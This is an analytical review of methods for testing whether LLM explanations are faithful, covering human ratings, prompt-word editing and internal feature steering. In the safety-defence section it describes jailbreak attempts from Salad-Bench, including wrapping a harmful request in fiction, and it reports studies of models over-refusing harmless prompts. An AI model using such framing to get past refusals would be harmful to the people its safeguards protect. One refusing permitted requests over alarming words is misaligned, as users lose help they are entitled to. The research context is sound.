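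Log-probability had instead done better in the removal tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that having a model's text without its probabilities may sometimes be no disadvantage. That holds if the goal is to satisfy readers. The participants could judge whether the highlighted passages resembled the summary, but not what the model would write without those passages.

The survey also compared the algorithms with one another, and its results differed from those of the removal test more than the researchers suggest when they call the two broadly consistent. For DistilBART on XSUM, C-LIME and L-SHAP had tied in the removal test, well ahead of PartitionSHAP. Participants favoured C-LIME significantly over L-SHAP, which they ranked last, but saw no significant difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57). The survey used only ten articles, so the result may not generalise, but it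 does not support the idea that practitioners can see which attribution is more faithful.

Another problem with ratings of written explanations is that nearly all of them are high. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained Llama models to give explanations more consistent with their decisions, then had three graduate students rate 80 explanations for plausibility. The average was 2.92 out of 3 before the training and 2.88 after it, which left almost no room for a better explanation to score higher. The ratings were enough to check that the training had not made the text worse, which was their purpose, and the paper states that they do not validate faithfulness.

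Explanations can also change the opinions that a study is trying to measure. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible an answer was on a scale from "impossible" to "very likely". Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by language models. The arguments changed people's ratings. A reader persuaded by an explanation that an answer is right may well think better of that explanation.

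### Why human judges cannot settle faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A judge who cannot see how the model produced its answer can only compare the explanation with how a person would have reached that answer. The judge's verdict therefore measures plausibility, regardless of the survey question.

Agreement with marks and labels that people supplied in advance is not a good test of whether an explanation is faithful, because these annotations record what a model ought to do rather than what it did. An explanation method has to work on wrong answers as well as right ones. If a model calls a film review positive because it ignored the "not" in "not good", a faithful explanation points to "good" and leaves out "not". Annotators who mark the evidence for the correct label, negative, will mark both words, so a method that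 wrongly gives "not" a high score will agree with them better than a faithful method does.

The studies of marked words mostly leave out explanations of the model's mistakes. Fayyaz and colleagues asked for reasons for the correct label, and Brandl and Eberle compared marks only where the model had answered correctly. Both choices are sensible ways to make the marks comparable.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues accept that their survey measures perception, but they believe their participants' experience with language models improves the judgements. Jacovi and Goldberg are less hopeful about expertise, citing 2019 work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too much.

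People are not reliable judges of their own reasons either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) points to experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. It concludes that a model that gives a plausible rationale should be credited only with writing rationales, not with explaining its decision.

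Direct comparisons support keeping faithfulness separate from agreement with human judgement. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) tested eight attribution methods on two older multilingual models. It measured faithfulness by whether a method gave matching words similar scores in a sentence and its translation, which avoids damaged inputs. The methods that did best on this test were not the ones that agreed best with human highlights.

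### The case for measuring agreement anyway

Agreement with human judgement still matters because people have to be able to use an explanation. An attribution that gives most of its score to a start-of-text token is little help to a fact-checker, even if it is perfectly accurate. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that a model's explanation of its own answer can be highly plausible, questionably faithful and still useful for making decisions, and that evaluators should measure this usefulness too. This seems right, provided nobody presents the explanation as the model's real reason. For example, a doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's notes without knowing whether it describes the model's computation.

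Disagreement with people can be more useful than agreement, because it can reveal a model that is right for the wrong reasons. One biography in Fayyaz and colleagues' data describes a man's surgical training and his MRCS, a British surgical qualification. The annotators marked "surgical training" and "MRCS" as evidence that he is a surgeon. When the researchers prompted Mistral-7B for its reasons, it output "MRCS", "surgical" and "His", which the annotators had not marked.

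Including "His" in the list lowers its F1 score. An auditor should also want to know whether the model is more likely to call someone a surgeon because he is a man. The list isn't enough to tell, since prompted lists did badly in the removal tests and "His" may be there only to fill a place. But the mismatch is a reason to run a quick test, changing the pronouns to "Her" and "her" and checking whether "surgeon" becomes less likely. If it does, the model has a bias that couldn't be seen from its correct answer.

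## Steering by editing the words an explanation highlights

One way to steer a model is to edit a word that an explanation highlights and see whether the output changes. For example, someone might change "His" to "Her" to see whether "surgeon" becomes less likely. This is practical because an engineer can use a successful edit without knowing why it worked. For the same reason, a successful edit can be weak evidence for the explanation that suggested it.

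### From a successful edit to a correct explanation

In the simplest version of the test, the evaluator deletes or replaces the word with the highest attribution score and runs the model again. The evaluator averages the shift in the target property, g(y′) − g(y), over many prompts, then repeats the test with randomly chosen words. If editing the top-scored word shifts g by 0.30 and editing a random word shifts it by 0.13, only the difference of 0.17 is due to the explanation's choice of word.

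Comprehensiveness with one deleted unit uses the same edit but measures any change in the output, whereas steering measures only movement towards the goal. If deleting "old" from the prompt about the old dog produces a completely different story that is just as sad, comprehensiveness is high but the shift in sadness is zero.

To get from "the edit worked" to "the explanation was right", an evaluator needs four premises:

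- Editing some other word would not have moved the output as far.
- The edit took away the word's influence and did nothing else, so the prompt still makes sense and the replacement has no effect of its own.
- The score reflects the behaviour of the explained model.
- The word that moves the output when edited is also the word that produced the original output.

The birthday party in the dog story violated the last premise because it made the story cheerful, whereas the trailing dots had made the original sad.

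### Shifting the sentiment of film reviews

Amara and colleagues ran this kind of test on ConceptX, their method for scoring the content words of a prompt. They asked language models whether short film-review sentences from SST-2 were positive or negative, and used each explanation method to pick the word most responsible for the answer. They then deleted that word or replaced it with its antonym, using a random word if ConceptNet listed no antonym.

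The table shows the mean change in the probability of the sentence's original sentiment, where a larger change is better. The ConceptX variants differ in how they treat left-out words when calculating the scores. The last variant compares responses with the sentiment itself rather than with the model's original response.

| Method that picks the word | Deletion, Gemma-3-4B | Deletion, Mistral-7B | Antonym, Gemma-3-4B | Antonym, Mistral-7B |
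|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.199 | 0.201 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.406 | 0.286 |
| ConceptX, deleting words | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| ConceptX, neutral words | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.327 | 0.321 |
| ConceptX, antonyms | 0.297 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.283 |
| ConceptX, aimed at sentiment | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.263 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a word | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.484 | 0.482 |

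In their abstract, Amara and colleagues report a sentiment shift of 0.252 for ConceptX against 0.131 for random edits, but they leave out the stronger methods. On Gemma, TokenSHAP reaches 0.333 with deletion, while the two main ConceptX variants reach 0.252 and 0.281. Asking GPT-4o mini for a word works better than any attribution method on either model.

ConceptX beats TokenSHAP on Mistral, but by less than it loses on Gemma. Amara and colleagues repeated the test on three random samples of sentences, and the standard deviations were around 0.01. ConceptX's best lead on Mistral with deletion was 0.017, which is less than two standard deviations. TokenSHAP's lead on Gemma over the ConceptX variant that deletes words was 0.052, or about five standard deviations. TokenSHAP also did better on GPT-4o mini, while ConceptX did better on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where TokenSHAP scored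 slightly below random.

Amara and colleagues suggest that some models rely more on function words such as "not" and "without", which TokenSHAP can pick but ConceptX cannot. This is plausible, and counting how often TokenSHAP picked such words for each model would test it.

As in the earlier tests, the random baseline selects from all the words while ConceptX selects only from content words, so part of ConceptX's advantage may come from that restriction.

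The type of edit also matters. On Gemma, replacing the word with an antonym instead of deleting it adds between 0.067 and 0.081 for every method in the table, including random choice. Comparing one method using antonyms with another using deletion would therefore confuse the effect of the edit with the effect of the explanation.

### Which model judged the edited sentence

Amara and colleagues write that a separate classifier scored the edited sentences, although the caption of their results table attributes the changes in probability to Gemma and Mistral, the models being explained. The classifier was a much smaller RoBERTa model that its developers had fine-tuned to recognise sentiment in tweets.

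The numbers are consistent with the changes having been measured on the separate classifier. Deleting the words chosen by GPT-4o mini produced a change of 0.417 in both the Gemma and the Mistral columns, and random deletions produced 0.132 and 0.133. Two different language models would be unlikely to react so similarly. GPT-4o mini's words also produced identical changes for the other two models, at 0.404.

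If RoBERTa did the scoring, the test measures how much a word contributes to RoBERTa's sentiment score for the sentence. Suppose Gemma had classified a sentence as negative because of a punctuation mark. A faithful explanation would highlight that mark, but deleting it would barely change RoBERTa's sentiment score. A method that wrongly highlighted "dumb" would do much better on the test.

This also explains why GPT-4o mini did so well. It received the sentence and the sentiment label, with an instruction to name the single word most responsible for conveying that sentiment. It could do this without any information about Gemma or Mistral. Amara and colleagues call this self-attribution, even though the words came from GPT-4o mini rather than from Gemma or Mistral.

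The evaluator can fix this with little extra work by having Gemma classify the edited sentence, as it did the original, and recording how both Gemma's and RoBERTa's outputs change. If editing a word changes RoBERTa's output but not Gemma's, the word is important to the sentence but not to the model under study.

### Defending a model against harmful prompts

The explained model does answer the edited prompts in ConceptX's other steering experiment. Amara and colleagues took 1,113 prompts from the safety benchmark Salad-Bench. Attackers might use these prompts to get harmful answers from a model. Each method picked one word to edit, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered the edited prompt, and a judge model labelled the answer safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of unsafe answers, so lower is better.

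| Defence | Success rate, deletion | Success rate, antonym |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.383 | 0.348 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| ConceptX, deleting words | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| ConceptX, neutral words | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| ConceptX, aimed at "harmful" | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a word | 0.233 | 0.278 |

Without any defence, the rate was 0.463. Two defences that don't use explanations also lowered it. Paraphrasing the whole prompt reduced it to 0.328, and adding a reminder to behave safely reduced it to 0.223, the best result in the study. With 1,113 prompts, a rate near 0.23 has a standard error of about 0.013, so the results for the reminder, GPT-4o mini's choice and the best ConceptX variant are too close to rank with confidence.

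Deleting the word that ConceptX chose cut the rate by 0.221, and deleting a random word cut it by 0.080. Random deletion therefore achieves

$$\frac{0.463 - 0.383}{0.463 - 0.242} = \frac{0.080}{0.221} \approx 36\%$$

of ConceptX's reduction. Paraphrasing achieves 61% of it. The extra 0.141 that ConceptX gains over random deletion is decent evidence that it finds words that matter more than the average word. It is weaker evidence that ConceptX ranks content words well. If half the words in these prompts were content words, and deleting the others had no effect, deleting a random content word would cut the rate by 0.160, or 72% of ConceptX's reduction.

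When the highlighted words were deleted, the variant that looked for words pushing the response towards "harmful" did no better than TokenSHAP, although it was built for this task. A larger embedding model improved its score from 0.315 to 0.262 but barely changed that of the best variant (0.242 to 0.236). An evaluator who had tried only the smaller model would have underrated explanations aimed at a particular quality.

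### Success and failure for the wrong reasons

Amara and colleagues list "Are steroids safe for women to use?" among the prompts from the dataset. GPT-4o mini picked "steroids" as the word most responsible for potential harm. Deleting it leaves "Are safe for women to use?", which is no longer a meaningful question. Mistral's response is likely to be safe, so the edit counts as a success. But the original question has a useful, harmless answer, which the user no longer gets.

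Deleting the topic of a request can stop a harmful answer even if something else made the attack work. For example, an attacker may wrap a request in a fictional scene because the model would otherwise refuse it. The model then complies because of the scene, and the topic word only determines what the answer is about, but deleting either may lower the attack success rate. Amara and colleagues think deleting words worked better here than replacing them with antonyms because it disrupted the sentence's structure and meaning more. If so, part of the success comes from damaging the request.

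Damage to a prompt can change the answer even when the request stays readable. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 4,160 cases in which four open-weight models had answered correctly, and tested which answers became wrong after typing errors were added to the prompt. Of the input properties compared, the best predictor of failure was how far the errors broke words into unfamiliar fragments. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied answers that flipped when a prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. Editing a highlighted word may likewise flip an answer even if the word's meaning did not matter.

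It is no safer to conclude that an explanation is wrong because an edit failed. A review that calls a film "dull", "lifeless" and "a waste of time" stays negative without "dull", because the other phrases are negative too. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports results for attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Input×Gradient, the gap between results with the top tokens kept and with them masked was 29.2 points on SQuAD, where an answer usually depends on a few words. On IMDb film reviews, the gap was 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 for random tokens. The attributions may have been worse on IMDb, but even if they were perfect, editing one highlighted word would be unlikely to change how the model classifies a long review.

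A poor replacement word can also make a good explanation score badly. Antonyms suit film reviews, where adjectives carry much of the sentiment, but many nouns have no antonym, so in the safety experiment the software often inserted a random word instead. ConceptX's lead over random choice shrank from 0.141 with deletion to 0.040 with antonyms. The highlighted words were the same in both cases, so this drop doesn't measure the quality of the explanation.

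### The controls an editing test needs

These problems suggest five controls, and the published experiments usually include only some of them.

Editing randomly chosen words shows how much the output changes when the explanation doesn't guide the choice. The random words should come from the same pool as the highlighted ones, so a method that scores only content words should be compared with edits to random content words.

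**Edits of equal size** keep a method from scoring higher just because it damages more of the prompt. The evaluator should match the number of tokens, the part of speech and the kind of edit as far as possible. Matching only the number of words is not enough, because one long word may be several tokens and the tokenizer may split a replacement into odd fragments.

Comparison with a method that uses no explanation shows whether the explanation adds anything. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, edits it to flip the label and then classifies the result. In one version, the model edits the text directly, while in another it first names the key reasons for its label and then changes those. The difference in success between the two versions measures what naming the reasons contributes.

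**Preserved usefulness** is whether the edited prompt still gets a good answer to the original request. Testing this for a safety defence requires harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tries to limit the damage from editing by asking the model to change only the reasons it named and by keeping the edited text close to the original.

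**Scoring by the explained model** ensures that the test is about that model. A judge may still rate the output, as in the safety experiment, but the explained model has to produce it. When the goal is to correct a single wrong token, the model's own logits are enough. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain such errors by attributing the difference between two logits,

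$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{correct token}),$$

to the words of the prompt. A difference of 2 means that the model considers the wrong token e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the correct one. If editing the top-ranked word lowers the difference to −1, the model now prefers the correct token by a factor of 2.7. This is a precise measure of progress towards the goal, but it covers only some failures. Tan and colleagues could identify a clear pair of tokens for 41% of the failures they collected on mathematics problems and for only 17% to 21% on three other benchmarks.

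Random words are also a fairly weak baseline. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study of training models to report which information they used, uses a stricter control. It gives some models the same training but with statements taken from other examples, so the format is right but the content doesn't fit. For prompt editing, an evaluator could delete from Gemma's prompt the word that ConceptX chose for Mistral. If this changes Gemma's output as much as deleting the word chosen for Gemma, ConceptX has found an important word in the sentence but nothing specific to Gemma.

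### What later studies found

The most thorough use of these controls is in *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a study of text classifiers. A language model rewrites a text until a BERT classifier changes its label. After each failed attempt, the language model gets feedback, such as a list of the words that an attribution method considers most important to BERT, and tries again. For comparison, the researchers also tried giving it no feedback, random words, or the least important words.

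The table shows the share of texts whose label changed after OLMo2-7B rewrote them. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the language model rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the most important words and the second for the least important.

| Words in the feedback | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
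| Random | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
| SHAP | 0.968 / 0.970 | 0.802 / 0.770 | 0.587 / 0.612 | 0.760 / 0.780 |
| AttnLRP | 0.978 / 0.980 | 0.768 / 0.776 | 0.596 / 0.562 | 0.810 / 0.764 |
| Gradient times input | 0.976 / 0.968 | 0.773 / 0.758 | 0.624 / 0.593 | 0.782 / 0.760 |
| LIME | 0.968 / 0.968 | 0.730 / 0.725 | 0.558 / 0.556 | 0.736 / 0.754 |

In 11 of the 16 comparisons, random words did better than the words an attribution method ranked most important. They beat all four methods on SNLI premises, where rewriting without feedback worked least often and good feedback had the most room to help. On IMDb, nearly every rewrite succeeded anyway, so we cannot use those results to tell good explanations from bad ones.

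Wang and colleagues write that the most important words consistently outperform the least important ones, but in these figures they do so in 9 of 16 comparisons, with one tie. The average advantage in success rate was only 1.09%, but the rewrites also needed 11.02% fewer edits. The reduction in edits is the better argument for the attributions, and success rates alone would not have shown it.

The attributions may be better than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues observed that the language models often ignored the listed words and rephrased whole sentences. A stricter test would allow changes only to the listed words. In addition, the model being explained was a small classifier, so the result may not hold for a text generator.

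Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, did test generators, and they measured side effects. They wanted four Llama models to stop refusing harmless requests that contain an alarming word. SHAP's choice of word matched the word that the dataset's creators had marked as the likely trigger with an accuracy of 0.82. The researchers then told the model to ignore the word, had a language model rephrase the request, or reduced the word's influence inside the network. (*GrAInS* (2025) likewise uses token attributions to decide how to change a model's activations.)

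All three interventions made all four models answer more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones. For Llama-2-13B, reducing the word's influence raised the share of harmless requests answered from 86.8% to 96.4% and the share of harmful requests answered from 28.5% to 44.0%. Rephrasing did slightly better on harmless requests, at 97.5%, and much better on harmful ones, at 32.0%. A test on harmless requests alone would have made the two interventions look almost equally good.

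Yuan and colleagues do not compare these results with rephrasing done without SHAP, or with instructions to ignore a random word. Such a comparison could change the conclusion, since paraphrasing that was not guided by an explanation changed many of Mistral's answers in the ConceptX experiment.

Prompt optimisation applies the same idea to instructions that a model uses many times. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) masks each segment of an instruction in turn, measures how the model's errors change, and selects four segments for possible editing. Averaging over many examples makes a lucky edit less likely to decide the outcome.

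However, the method calculates its scores only from examples that the model got wrong. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, masking a segment can correct some of these errors but cannot add any. The scores therefore don't measure whether a segment keeps other answers right, and an edit that fixes ten errors may cause twenty new ones. The evaluator also has to test the edited instruction on examples that the model originally got right.

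## Steering by changing the features an explanation names inside the model

When an explanation names a feature inside the network, an evaluator can change that feature while the model is writing, which tests the explanation more directly than editing the prompt does. Suppose researchers have labelled a feature "coffee". If the label describes what the feature does to the output, raising the feature should make the model write about coffee, and lowering it should make the model less likely to mention coffee.

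### How to raise or lower a feature

At every layer of the network, each token has an activation x, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature and nearly all entries zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of x by adding up the directions of the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, z_j is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. The features get their labels only after training, usually from a language model that reads passages in which a feature was active.

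To steer the model, an evaluator sets one entry, z_f, to a chosen value α and rebuilds the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back x − x̂, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The result simplifies to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f.$$

Suppose an invented activation has only two numbers, x = (8, 6), and its "coffee" feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a current value of 1. Raising the feature to 5 adds four times the direction, which gives (10.4, 9.2). Lowering it from 1 to 0 instead gives (7.4, 5.2). The rest of the network then runs on the altered activation.

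A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish activations on texts about coffee from other activations, and its weights form the direction. A steering vector is often the average activation on texts about coffee minus the average on other texts. With either one, the evaluator adds α times the direction to x, and a negative α weakens the concept.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to give every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, so each of the lens's features is a single token, such as "coffee". The tuned lens first applies a learned correction for that layer. Researchers built both lenses to read activations, not to change them. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) adapted them for steering in *Towards Unifying Interpretability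 and Control*. Their method raises the chosen token's score, then converts the scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the matrix.

### Whether a "coffee" feature produces text about coffee

Bhalla and colleagues tested all these tools on ten topics, including coffee, chess, yoga, snow and San Francisco. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the opening of a haiku or a question about a favourite joke, so that almost any topic could plausibly come up. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

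The intervention success rate is the share of 30-token outputs that contain the topic word after the intervention. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated the coherence of each output, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its average ratings correlated with those of human raters, with coefficients between 0.71 and 0.94.

The same value of α can be a small change for one tool and a large one for another. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared the tools by how far they moved the activation relative to its length:

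$$\frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

In the two-number example, raising "coffee" to 5 moves the activation by 4. The activation's original length is 10, so the relative change is 0.4.

Of these methods, the lenses generally did best. The logit lens had a success rate of about 0.5 and the tuned lens about 0.6 with coherence still within one point of the unedited model's average. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to succeed as often. But prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. GPT-2 small had no prompting test because it does not follow instructions. Prompting also generally did best on three harder targets: religious references, gendered language and writing in French.

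The lenses lead partly because of how the test defines success. The logit lens's "coffee" feature is by definition tied to the score of the token "coffee", and the test checks for that word. An autoencoder feature that made the model write about espresso and baristas without using the word would fail, although most readers would say the text was about coffee.

Some of the failures did reveal labels that were close but wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes really represents "beans" and "coffee beans", so raising it only sometimes leads to mentions of coffee.

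The coherence ratings are less reliable for single outputs than on average. When the "yoga" feature of a sparse autoencoder was raised, Gemma 2 wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree. The judge gave this a 6 for coherence, but gave only a 5 to a more sensible passage about feeling at peace in a yoga studio.

### A stricter score

A user who asks for a cake recipe and gets a paragraph about coffee has not been helped, even if the paragraph is fluent. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced in January 2025, therefore tests steering on ordinary instructions. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

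$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If the last rating could be 0.01, the score would be 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 100), or about 0.03. As a rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the score approaches zero, so the benchmark gives zero to any response with a zero rating. A fluent and helpful recipe that never mentions coffee gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0 and scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A response that repeats "coffee" endlessly and ignores the recipe also scores zero.

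Because the ratings are whole numbers, a response with no zero rating scores at least 1. Responses steered with sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165 on AxBench, so at least 83.5% of them must have received a zero on at least one rating. The average doesn't show whether the concept was missing or the steering had ruined the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from a public list of sparse-autoencoder labels. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, chose the strength that scored best on five of them and reported its score on the other five.

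They also tested detection, meaning how well each method recognises text that contains the concept. Some test passages were deliberately difficult, such as those using a related word in a different sense. The table gives the averages, with detection measured by AUROC.

| Method | Detection | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
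| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the model best, and sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple difference of averages. The linear probe was one of the worst methods for steering, although it was nearly the best at detecting concepts. When Wu and colleagues replaced each labelled autoencoder feature with the one that best detected the concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

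Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders did poorly partly because of their labels. The automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. The autoencoders for the 2B model were also trained on its base version, not the instruction-following version that the researchers steered.

### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature can detect something well without making the model produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call a feature an input feature if it mainly responds to what the model has read, and an output feature if it mainly affects what the model writes next. They score each feature for both roles.

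They start by using the logit lens to find the 20 tokens most closely tied to the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among these 20. For the output score, they raise the feature sharply while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens among the model's next-word predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, they calculate

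$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

with and without the intervention. The output score is the difference.

One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues raised it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". The label "primary" therefore correctly describes what the feature detects but poorly predicts what it makes the model write. Similarly, a feature that detects "coffee" might make a model write "shop" or "beans", and "coffee" would still be the right label for what it detects.

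A feature in a later layer shows the opposite pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it moderately made the model write about a girl with messy hair. Someone who labelled the feature only from the words that activate it would probably have missed this effect.

Input features were most common in the first half of the network's layers and output features in the last third. Few features scored high on both. This may explain why Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders and lenses pushed activations in almost unrelated directions for the same topic, even when both interventions worked. They suspect that the autoencoder features represent words the model has already processed, while the lenses represent the word it is about to produce.

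Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
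| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Only part of the two- to threefold improvement they report comes from choosing better features. Their unfiltered scores were already higher than the original ones, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. At layer 31, this difference accounts for three-quarters of the total gain. Filtering raised their own unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

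Filtering also reduces the number of concepts a user can steer. In a separate test by Arad and colleagues, a much looser cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts, including those for which the autoencoder had no suitable output feature.

### Better labels and a second reply to AxBench

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench by replacing the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted which posts had the tag. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score above 0.001, then selected the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

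With these features and labels, sparse autoencoders scored close to the AxBench reference for LoRA on several of the websites, though prompting still did better. The result shows that the original labels had made the autoencoders look worse than they are. It does not establish that they steer as well as LoRA, because the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts and the new autoencoder scores came from popular topics with simple names. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts, so LoRA might have too.

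Jørgensen and Hansen don't think easier topics explain everything, because the gap between autoencoders and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed. This is a good argument about the labels, since only the concept rating, of the three ratings, depends on them.

They also chose a separate strength for each feature. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. The new study did use more instructions to choose each strength, 20 instead of 10, which should make the choice less noisy.

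Removing the output-score filter changed the new results only modestly. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen had chosen purely because they detected a topic could often make the model produce it too. The distinction between input and output features is therefore a tendency, and it may matter less for common topics with accurate labels.

Some of the zero scores on AxBench may also be the judge's mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that got a concept rating of 0 even though they were about the right topic or one very close to it.

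### Whether clearer features steer better

If a good label were enough for good steering, the autoencoders with the most interpretable features should also steer best. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 90 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For the interpretability score, a language model described each feature from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate it. The steering score came from AxBench.

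They compared every possible pair of autoencoders and asked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Without ties, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If no pairs were tied, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, where tau was 0.54. Tau was slightly negative among those with 520 or more, but these groups were too small to show a real reversal.

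The difference between detecting and producing would lead us to expect a weak relationship, because this interpretability score measures only how well a description predicts when a feature is active. The study also compared averages for whole autoencoders, so it does not show how well any single feature's label predicts that feature's effect.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much raising them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Compared with selection by output score, this improved steering by 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models in their results table, although the abstract gives an average of 52.52%. After this selection, tau between interpretability and the improvement in steering was −0.069.

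Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that interpretability no longer matters for the most effective features and may even be harmful. The second tau uses the percentage improvement rather than the final score. An autoencoder that rises from 0.10 to 0.20 improves by 100%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.30 improves by only 50% but steers better. The more interpretable autoencoders tended to start with higher scores, so they had less room for a large percentage gain.

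### Side effects and the choice of strength

Steering results depend on how strongly the evaluator steers the model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied steering vectors for 50 behaviours to Llama 3.1 8B. As the strength increased, the target behaviour usually became more evident and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A failure at one strength may therefore mean that the steering was too weak, or that it was strong enough to degrade the text.

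The right strength also differs between features. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest strength that raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Of 100 features in one layer, 23 needed a strength of 2, 39 needed 3 and 25 needed 5. Another 12 had not reached the target even at 20. An evaluator who tested all 100 at a strength of 2 would have wrongly rejected most of the features that work.

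Features with close neighbours in the autoencoder's dictionary tended to need less steering strength. Khan and colleagues suggest this is because raising one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 4 along one is also a push of 2 along the other. Steering with a "coffee" feature might therefore work partly through neighbours that the explanation doesn't describe.

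Comparing methods at only one steering strength can be misleading. Suppose method A raises the concept rating by 1.3 points with a side-effect score of 0.12, and method B raises it by 0.9 points with a score of 0.05. Method B has the lower side-effect score in this comparison, but at a lower strength, method A might also raise the rating by 0.9 points with a score of only 0.03.

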